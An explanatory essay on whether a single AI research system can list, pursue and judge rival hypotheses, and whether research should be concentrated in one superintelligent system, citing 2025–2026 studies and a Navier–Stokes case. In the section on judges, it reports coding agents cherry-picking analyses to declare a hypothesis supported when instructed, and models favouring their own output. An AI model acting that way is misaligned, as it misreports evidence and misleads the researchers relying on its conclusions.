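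*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that a named researcher be responsible for each question a team pursues and have real authority to reject an AI's proposals. This would keep people in control of how research effort is allocated, but a researcher who chooses only from the AI's list cannot choose a hypothesis missing from it.

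## Whether one AI system can hold rival hypotheses, 2024–2026

A single research system would both propose its own hypotheses and investigate them. To hold rival hypotheses, it would need three abilities that are easy to confuse: listing different hypotheses, pursuing them with real effort, and judging them by different standards.

If an AI system had studied stomach ulcers in 1960, it could have listed bacteria as a possible cause within a second. To pursue the idea, it would have had to use a silver stain and keep its cultures for longer than two days. To judge the idea fairly, it would have had to check whether ulcers came back after treatment as well as whether they healed. It could easily have stopped at listing, which is also the ability that researchers have tested most.

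### How varied the answers are

Language models often give similar answers to the same open-ended request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 such requests, taken from real chatbot conversations, 50 times. They scored similarity on a scale where texts with the same meaning come close to 1 and unrelated texts close to 0. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

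In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these scores need a better comparison. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, even if they express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs like this typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20–32% of them score above 0.8. Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but less than the raw scores suggest.

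In a direct count of ideas, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models mentioned a river, and the rest were spread across many rarer comparisons. Nobody knows whether people's metaphors would be more varied, and they might not be, because the river is an ancient human metaphor for time.

When the models were asked to write like a poet known for startling imagery, the similarity scores fell. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could easily be due to chance. An instruction to be original may therefore change the wording more than the ideas.

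### Theories from 25 models and 73 scholars

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much closer to research than one using metaphors. In it, 13 senior researchers, 60 doctoral scholars and 25 language models predicted which academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality. Participants chose the features of a paper they thought mattered most, such as the share of women among its authors, and said whether each made the topic more or less likely. They also chose pairs of features they thought worked together, and wrote a theory to explain their choices.

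Li and colleagues scored the predictions against a statistical analysis of a large set of papers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing averages 0. They then combined each group's predictions and scored the result.

| Task | One person, on average | One model, on average | All people combined | All models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
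| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The average model matched or beat the average person on every task except the last, where both groups were guessing and the difference was negligible. But people gained more from combining their predictions. On the first task, combining raised their score by 0.173 and the models' by 0.059. This was the only task on which the combined scores differed by more than chance could readily explain. The human lead on single features also held when Li and colleagues compared groups of equal size, so it was not due to there being 73 people and 25 models.

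The people gained more because they made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. By Li and colleagues' measures, human predictions were 86% more diverse than the models' on average. The gap was wider for the written theories. A program that groups similar texts placed 92–100% of the models' theories in a dense cluster, compared with 10–32% of the human ones. Some of that gap may reflect writing style, which varies from person to person but may be shared across the models. The predictions are better evidence because choosing features doesn't involve writing style.

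People also shared blind spots with the models. The share of women among a paper's authors was one of the best predictors of whether it discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 participants chose it. Adding more people or models would probably not have corrected this.

### Agents that discuss their ideas

One way to seek more variety is to have several AI agents talk to each other. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss 20 research topics and write more than 10,000 proposals. They ran 50 separate discussions for each topic and type of group, then estimated how many effectively different proposals they produced.

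Groups of agents playing early-career researchers, with no leader, scored 8.08. Groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65, although a designer might have picked them for their variety. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. Seniority alone does not explain it, because agents playing senior researchers produced more varied proposals than those playing junior researchers when they talked as equals.

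Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the effective number of different proposals only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Having agents write down their ideas before seeing anyone else's gave more variety at the start, and splitting them into subgroups kept them criticising one another for longer. These results fit the advice drawn from human groups to delay some sharing. But with o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, subgroups seemed to reduce variety.

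The 50 discussions in each set could not influence one another but often produced similar proposals, so separate memories do not guarantee different ideas. At the end of each discussion, an "editor" agent or the group itself merged everything into one proposal, so a group could discuss rival hypotheses and then submit only one. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the experiment measures how the groups list hypotheses, not how they pursue them.

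### Whether a system puts effort into a rival

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human teams had earlier tested this with the same survey data. Each agent did the task 20 times with no memory of its other attempts.

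To build each statistical model, the analysts had to decide, for example, which countries to include and how to measure immigration. Alizadeh and colleagues scored each pair of models by the share of decisions they had in common, from 0 to 1. Claude Code's models typically scored about 0.45, the same as those of a sample of 20 human teams, while Codex's scored 0.70. Claude Code ran 1,058 models and Codex ran 359. Both agents reached estimates close to the human ones.

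This is good evidence that one system can use varied methods without anyone assigning it roles. But the scores include pairs of models from the same attempt, so they do not measure how much the attempts differed from each other. All the attempts also tested the same hypothesis, and an agent can vary its methods without ever considering a rival hypothesis.

Tests by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, are less encouraging. The group gives models tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65% on these tasks in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts.

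A habit of relying on first attempts would especially harm unpopular hypotheses, whose early tests often fail for reasons unrelated to whether they are true, as Marshall's early cultures did. But Epoch did not ask the models to work on rival hypotheses, and an operator could require more attempts.

A system that pursues several hypotheses also has to respond sensibly when one of them fails. After Li and colleagues showed people and language models the correct results, the models changed their theories 42% more than the people. People changed their theories more when their predictions had been worse, but the models changed theirs by about the same amount however wrong they had been. Li and colleagues suspect that the models were writing a new answer to a longer prompt and had no stored belief to revise. If so, a designer could store the beliefs outside the language model.

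### A belief within each theory and a weight between theories

Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, show what such stored beliefs might look like. Their simulated agents consider two theories of burning. According to the phlogiston theory, a burning solid loses mass, and according to the oxygen theory, it gains mass. For each theory, an agent keeps estimates of what it should observe if that theory is true. Separately, it keeps a weight for how strongly it favours each theory. In each round:

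1. The agent makes an observation and hears from its neighbours, who may share their estimates, their weights or both.
2. It works out how probable the observation was under each theory and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
3. It adjusts its estimates within each theory to fit the observation, then moves them part of the way back to the theory's original assumptions.

The agent scores each theory before adjusting the estimates, so a theory loses support for a bad prediction even if its supporters can explain the result afterwards.

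Hallgren and colleagues compared these agents with others that kept a single set of estimates instead of rival theories. An agent of the second kind can gradually change its prediction from a loss of mass to a gain, but its memory contains no record that one explanation has replaced another.

In an experiment by Hallgren and colleagues, 24 agents came to favour phlogiston, and then the evidence changed to support oxygen. Four agents saw the new evidence clearly, while the other 20 could barely see it. Every agent could communicate with all the others, and the researchers varied what the agents shared.

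| What agents shared | The 20 agents' support for oxygen | The 20 agents' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rose slowly | Less accurate than when sharing estimates |
| Estimates within each theory | Rose even more slowly | Slightly better than with no sharing |
| Weights between theories | Approached certainty | Less accurate than when sharing both |
| Both | Approached certainty sooner | More accurate than when sharing weights alone |

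Sharing weights spread the change of theory, while sharing estimates mostly improved predictions. Sharing only estimates may have slowed the change because it made the phlogiston theory's predictions fit the new evidence, which hid the theory's failure.

In another experiment, half the agents saw only how much gas a burning solid absorbed, and the other half saw only how its mass changed. When they shared only estimates, the agents that saw the gas data favoured phlogiston and those that saw the mass data favoured oxygen. When they also shared weights, all the agents favoured oxygen.

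The model shows that one program can easily keep rival theories separate. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that it does not demonstrate a benefit from keeping a disfavoured theory, because neither theory ever drops out. The agents also do not choose their experiments, so evidence about both theories keeps arriving whatever they believe. If they had to choose experiments, as the ten doctors did, sharing weights might spread a mistaken rejection as quickly as a correct one. A research system might do better to record every copy's weights but let some copies work without seeing them.

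### What a designer can impose

The argument that one AI system could hold rival hypotheses depends on how much control its designer would have. The designer could assign roles, start copies from different random seeds, give them separate memories, train them on different data, and reserve part of the budget for hypotheses that most copies rate poorly. These measures don't require stubborn scientists or slow communication. Quality-diversity programs already reserve places for weaker kinds of solution.

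The evidence for these measures is mixed. Assigning roles looks like the weakest of them, because the interdisciplinary experts in Chen and colleagues' study produced the least varied proposals. With seeds and separate memories, Claude Code used a wide range of methods, but Codex used a narrower range.

Different training data would address the cause more directly, because copies with the same training share assumptions and blind spots that changing their roles will not remove. A copy that had never read Palmer's 1954 survey, for example, could not have inherited its conclusion. But using models from several companies may not be enough, since Jiang and colleagues found that such models give similar answers. When Chen and colleagues mixed models from three companies within groups, the same kinds of group still produced the most and least varied proposals. A designer would probably have to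 make the training data differ on purpose, which none of these experiments tried.

Reserving computing time for an unpopular hypothesis is the most direct way to make a system pursue it, but doesn't guarantee that the copies of the system use that time well. A copy could use all its time on weak experiments and report that the idea had failed. Reserving time also doesn't help with hypotheses that no copy has thought of.

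### One judge for many researchers

Even if copies list and pursue different hypotheses, a single judge can undo that variety at the end. Alizadeh and colleagues showed how this might happen when they told Claude Code and Codex to try various defensible analyses and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 2 of 20. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5.

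Claude Code seldom loosened its rule for what counted as support. More often it stated no rule, and the number of its conclusions that quoted a rule set in advance fell from ten to two. Telling the agents that they believed the hypothesis had much less effect. The experiment shows that the agents can obey an improper instruction, but it does not show that they would cherry-pick without one. Still, one instruction given to every copy was enough to make nearly all the verdicts agree, regardless of the analyses behind them.

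A judge can also have poor standards without being given bad instructions. In Li and colleagues' study, a language model and two senior academics rated the theories without knowing who had written them, and preferred the models' theories, which were longer and more elaborate. The language model gave higher ratings to theories with more causal steps, but those theories did not predict the results any better. The academics' ratings agreed closely with the language model's, so checking the predictions would have solved this problem, but adding a human judge would not have.

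Jiang and colleagues found a different weakness in automatic judges. They collected ratings from 25 people for each chatbot answer and compared them with scores from AI systems. The scores matched the ratings less well when the answers were similarly good or when people disagreed about them. If the same is true of hypotheses, an AI judge would be least reliable when rival hypotheses are closely matched, which is when a field most needs to keep pursuing both. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A judge with that preference might favour hypotheses from copies of itself over better ones from other sources.

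Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects a true hypothesis 20% of the time. If five judges err independently and the majority decides, they reject it about 6% of the time. If the five are copies that always make the same mistakes, they still reject it 20% of the time.

A designer could give the judges different standards, like those of Kuhn's astronomers, with one judge scoring hypotheses on simplicity and another on accuracy. The designer could also require each judge to fix its rule before it receives any results. Perhaps more importantly, a rejected hypothesis could keep a small share of the computing time, so that new evidence could still show that the judge was wrong.

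### Telling real diversity from apparent diversity

Comparing what hypotheses predict is a better test of their variety than comparing their wording, because differently worded hypotheses can make the same predictions. "Too much acid", "stress that raises acid" and "a diet that raises acid" are three explanations of ulcers, but all predict that a drug against acid will help and an antibiotic will not. The bacterial hypothesis predicts that an antibiotic will stop ulcers from coming back.

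A convincing test would use questions that examiners had already answered in unpublished experiments, including some where the unpopular hypothesis was right. It could check each of the three abilities separately:

- *Listing:* the examiners ask many copies for hypotheses, ask independent researchers the same question, and count two hypotheses as different only if a feasible experiment could tell them apart.
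- *Pursuing:* they show the system some early results that, by bad luck, count against the right hypothesis. They record how much more work it does on that hypothesis, and outside experts grade the experiments without knowing which hypothesis the system favours.
- *Judging:* they give the same evidence to several of the system's judges, then swap the names of the hypotheses to see whether the verdicts follow the evidence or the names.

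The examiners should also check whether the copies fail on the same questions. Suppose each of two copies misses the right hypothesis 30% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 9% of the time. If both miss it 27% of the time, the second copy finds a right hypothesis that the first missed on only 3% of the questions, even if their answers look very different.

The comparison with independent researchers may become harder. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people online, they suspected that language models had written most of what they received.

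## The case for and against a single superintelligent researcher

With enough care, a designer could probably build one AI system that lists, pursues and judges rival hypotheses. This would not settle whether most of the world's research should go through such a system, even a superintelligent one.

The closest existing debate is about who should build and control advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, and thinks a singleton could solve coordination problems that rival powers cannot. A single research system would be narrower than a singleton, since it would control only research.

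### The argument from transient diversity

People who oppose a single research system can argue as follows:

1. On hard questions, a community reliably finds the right answer only if somebody keeps testing the rival hypotheses long enough.
2. A single research system tends to drop rivals too early.
3. When it does, nobody outside the system can correct the mistake.
4. Society should therefore not route most research through one system.

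The conclusion also assumes that reliability is worth what it costs in time and money.

The evidence for continuing to test rival hypotheses is good, but it covers only hard questions on which researchers learn only about the options they try. It also doesn't show who should do the testing. Ten copies of one program could keep testing two hypotheses as well as ten doctors could, so the value of testing rivals is not by itself a reason to prefer many systems to one.

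Whether one system would drop rivals too early depends partly on what it concentrates.

| What one system concentrates | Where this did harm | Where it did little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Zollman's small groups of myopic scientists with two nearly equal methods | Larger groups, easier problems, and doctors who wait for strong evidence before dropping a treatment |
| Priors and methods | Laboratories that share a slightly better prediction program | Laboratories that share a much better one |
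| Allocation | A planner who is confident in a false estimate | A planner with good estimates, or a program such as MAP-Elites that reserves places for weaker designs |
| Judgment | Soviet biology after 1948 | Problems with a test that nobody can dispute |

The Zollman effect is one of the weaker reasons to fear a single system. It comes from shared information, and a patient system could share every result among its copies with little risk. Shared priors are a stronger reason, because patience does not get a hypothesis tested if every copy gives it a probability near zero.

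The system's operator also affects whether unlikely hypotheses get studied. Suppose the operator reserves some effort for 50 of them, each with an independent 1% chance of being right. There is about a 60% chance that all 50 are wrong. If they are, a manager who wants to save money will have a persuasive case for ending the reserve, even if it was a good idea.

The claim that nobody could correct the system matters most in the long run. Suppose today's researchers settle 1,000 questions a year, get 1% of them wrong, and take ten years to correct each mistake. The number of uncorrected mistakes levels off at 100. Now suppose one AI system replaces them and makes half as many mistakes, but nobody is left to correct it. Its uncorrected mistakes reach 100 after 20 years and 500 after a century.

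The system could recheck its conclusions against new data and catch mistakes that came from bad luck, but not those that came from a faulty method, such as Palmer's stain. The argument against a single researcher is therefore strongest for mistakes that all the system's copies share, and nobody knows how common those would be in a superintelligent system.

### What one system could do better

The best case for a single system starts with its ability, as a central planner, to imitate any decentralised scheme. It could divide its copies into separate groups, delay the exchange of results, start some copies with beliefs they are slow to revise, or choose projects by lottery.

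One system could also coordinate research in ways that independent researchers seldom manage. If its copies all valued the group's success, they would have no reason to free-ride, race for credit or hide their plans from one another, and they could hand over half-finished work. The system would detect when two groups were about to run the same experiment by accident. Some repetition is useful, though, as when Skirrow's laboratory confirmed Marshall's findings.

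A superintelligent system might also reduce the time a field loses to premature convergence. If it could do forty years of research in a month, the field might lose a few weeks instead of a generation. This would help most in subjects that need only computing. Clinical research would still have to wait for results, since an ulcer takes months to come back after treatment.

These are serious advantages, and they show that a single system would not necessarily abandon rival hypotheses. The remaining objections are about whether it would keep them, and whether anyone could tell if it didn't.

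### What a planner cannot easily copy

A planner can copy a community's organisation without copying the different experiences that made its members disagree, such as Robin Warren's work with tissue samples. A planner with mistaken priors could set up a hundred separate groups and pass its mistakes on to all of them.

An advocate of the single system can answer that a superintelligence would be *well calibrated*, meaning that about 1% of the hypotheses it rated at 1% would turn out to be right. It would then reserve an appropriate amount of effort for them. But checking the calibration requires testing those hypotheses. If the true figure were 3%, testing 300 of them would turn up about nine correct ones instead of three. A system that never tests hypotheses it rates at 1% produces no such data. The ten doctors' problem therefore also applies to the system's judgment, which it learns about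 only where it chooses to test it.

Human research communities also fail to think of some hypotheses. A single system that had read every discipline might miss fewer of them than any human field does, but it would lack outsiders who arrive with a different problem, as Patrick Blackett did with continental drift.

Letting somebody else judge is a simple remedy for the danger of a single judge, but it gives up part of the proposal, because the system would no longer do all three jobs.

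The hardest objection to answer is that a single system would leave no comparison group. Soviet biology could be compared with the work of foreign geneticists. Without such a group, a field that had taken a wrong turn would look the same as one that had reached the limit of what anyone could discover. The system could keep a separate group inside itself for comparison, but its operator could close that group.

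*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, raises a similar problem. It considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A merged project could adopt checks and balances, but it could abandon these policies more easily than a company can get rid of its competitors. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose malpractice, and innovation might slow.

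In favor of a single project, companies competing to build AGI may rush and neglect safety, and merging them would reduce that pressure. Forethought's best guess was that merging would probably do more harm than good, but it was very unsure. Its main reason was the danger of concentrated political power, which is a separate problem from scientific error, though the point about outsiders applies to both.

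The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers could get superhuman abilities by combining many AI services that each do a limited task, rather than by building one agent. He also thought that people could make it hard for AI systems to deceive them together by putting the same question to several different systems that had no contact with each other. This would also help against mistakes, provided the systems did not all make the same ones.

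### The Navier–Stokes problem in 2026

Mathematics ought to be the easiest subject for a single system, because experiments cannot mislead the system by chance and the program Lean can check every step of a proof. AI systems and human mathematicians have had a chance to work on the same famous problem.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed at some point, an event called *blowup*. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer since 2000.

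After 2013 most researchers looked for blowup with computer simulations and then tried to turn a simulated flow into a proof. In Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers, building flows from infinitely many layers and driving them with an outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the pair as oddballs in the field. By 2023 they had produced blowup in a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but their force was too irregular for the prize. Although few researchers used their method, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called it "one of the major promising approaches".

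OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company's agents solved the problem. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and set a new model to work on all the open ones. It divided the agents into groups whose members could talk to one another. It gave some groups versions of the Navier–Stokes question aimed at proving that flows stay smooth, and gave others versions aimed at proving blowup.

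About 100 agents then took about 50 hours to prove blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other prize problems. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then later collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. A group of about 10,000 agents finished a proof of blowup with a smooth outside force 88 hours after the first agents started. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

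The run OpenAI described supports the case for a single system. One operator gave opposite hypotheses to different groups of agents, kept the groups partly separate and combined their ideas later, an approach much like the one the models support. But OpenAI did not describe a comparable run in which all the agents shared everything, so we can't tell how much the separation helped.

The agents also had a cached copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's result relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The two had spent years developing a method that most of their colleagues did not use, and the agents then needed less than four days to reach the result. A system that did nearly all research would have to develop such little-used methods itself.

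OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof was correct and answered the official question, which allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. But many experts cared more about whether a fluid could blow up without one. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre as saying, "The most important problem is unsolved." Within days of OpenAI's announcement, three other mathematicians proved that its method could never work without an outside force.

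In November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved blowup without a force, with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they computed an approximate solution and then proved that an exact one lay close to it. This was the approach most of the field had expected to work, but the minority method had already settled the version with a force.

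Lean can rule out a false proof, but it cannot determine whether the proof addresses the version of the problem most worth solving. In this case outside experts made that judgment, and a separate team produced the missing result. If OpenAI's system had been the only researcher and judge, the search might have stopped in September. It might also have continued, since OpenAI's agents had already solved the unforced version of the Euler problem.

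The rivalry between the two teams did harm that a single system would have avoided. In August, Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and they wanted time to write up the proof properly. They published early because news of their progress had reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologised for one paper, which he called "AI slop". Live Science quotes Tao's fear that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour is enough to prompt a huge AI effort to compete with them.

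The two teams were also less independent than they might seem. They started from the same Spanish work, and OpenAI began because of a rumour about the other team. Buckmaster had put drafts into OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says that none of its staff or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

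Some mathematicians think the main danger is that AI will answer questions without helping anyone understand them. In a declaration quoted in Cornelißen's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal call problem-solving only a "tool and proxy" for insight. De Toffoli and Duede, in *After Math* (2026), distinguish a proof that a machine can check from one that people can follow and use in later work, and argue that mathematicians want both. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that some human proofs already take a whole community to absorb.

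Nguyen may well be right about mathematics in the long run. But when a single system does the research, human understanding has a practical use, because people who cannot follow the system's work cannot easily see which questions it has neglected.

### Four arrangements and their costs

Society could have several independent research systems, or one system with safeguards such as semi-isolated teams, a protected budget for minority hypotheses, and a separate evaluator. Each arrangement reduces only some kinds of concentration.

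| Arrangement | Information | Priors and methods | Allocation | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent systems | Reduced if they delay sharing | Reduced if their training differs | Reduced | Reduced |
| Semi-isolated teams in one system | Reduced | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Protected minority budget | Unchanged | Unchanged | Partly reduced | Unchanged |
| Separate evaluator | Unchanged | Reduced only if it uses other methods | Unchanged | Reduced |

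Several independent systems offer the most protection but probably have the most drawbacks. Their owners would repeat some of one another's work, keep secrets, and have a reason to neglect safety to win. Each extra project also raises the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system. The protection could be small, since models from different companies often give similar answers, and it might not last. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government.

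Semi-isolated teams are much cheaper, because an operator only has to control which copies see which results. However, good ideas take longer to reach other teams, and each team may waste time on a dead end that another has already explored. In laboratory science, repeating experiments in this way could waste materials or put more patients at risk.

The delay from a protected minority budget is easier to estimate. Suppose a programme would take ten years if the system put all its effort into the leading hypothesis, and that progress is proportional to effort. Reserving 5% of that effort for rival hypotheses adds about six months. If the reserve would save the field twenty years should the leading hypothesis be wrong, it is worth having when the chance of that error is more than about 2.6%.

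That estimate assumes that the right rival gets enough of the reserve. If the system runs 1,000 copies, a 5% reserve is 50 copies. If each rival needs ten to make any progress, the reserve can support only five rivals at a time, and somebody still has to choose them. An operator could let outsiders choose some of them, which would bring in different priors but also some bad ideas, such as Duesberg's.

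A separate evaluator could repeat a random tenth of the system's experiments, which would add about a tenth to the cost of experiments. The evaluator would miss an isolated mistake nine times out of ten, but if a faulty method had spoiled 30 experiments, it would have a 96% chance of repeating at least one of them. It could notice the fault only by using a different method, so it would need its own equipment and expertise. It would also need a budget that the system's operator could not cut and the freedom to publish its findings.

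An evaluator also has to understand the work, which can take far longer than producing it. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, Lei and Ren (2026) needed two papers to give a readable account of OpenAI's proof, and they claim no original mathematics of their own. In November Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for prime numbers. The proof was an enormous Lean file with no version for human readers, and Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it.
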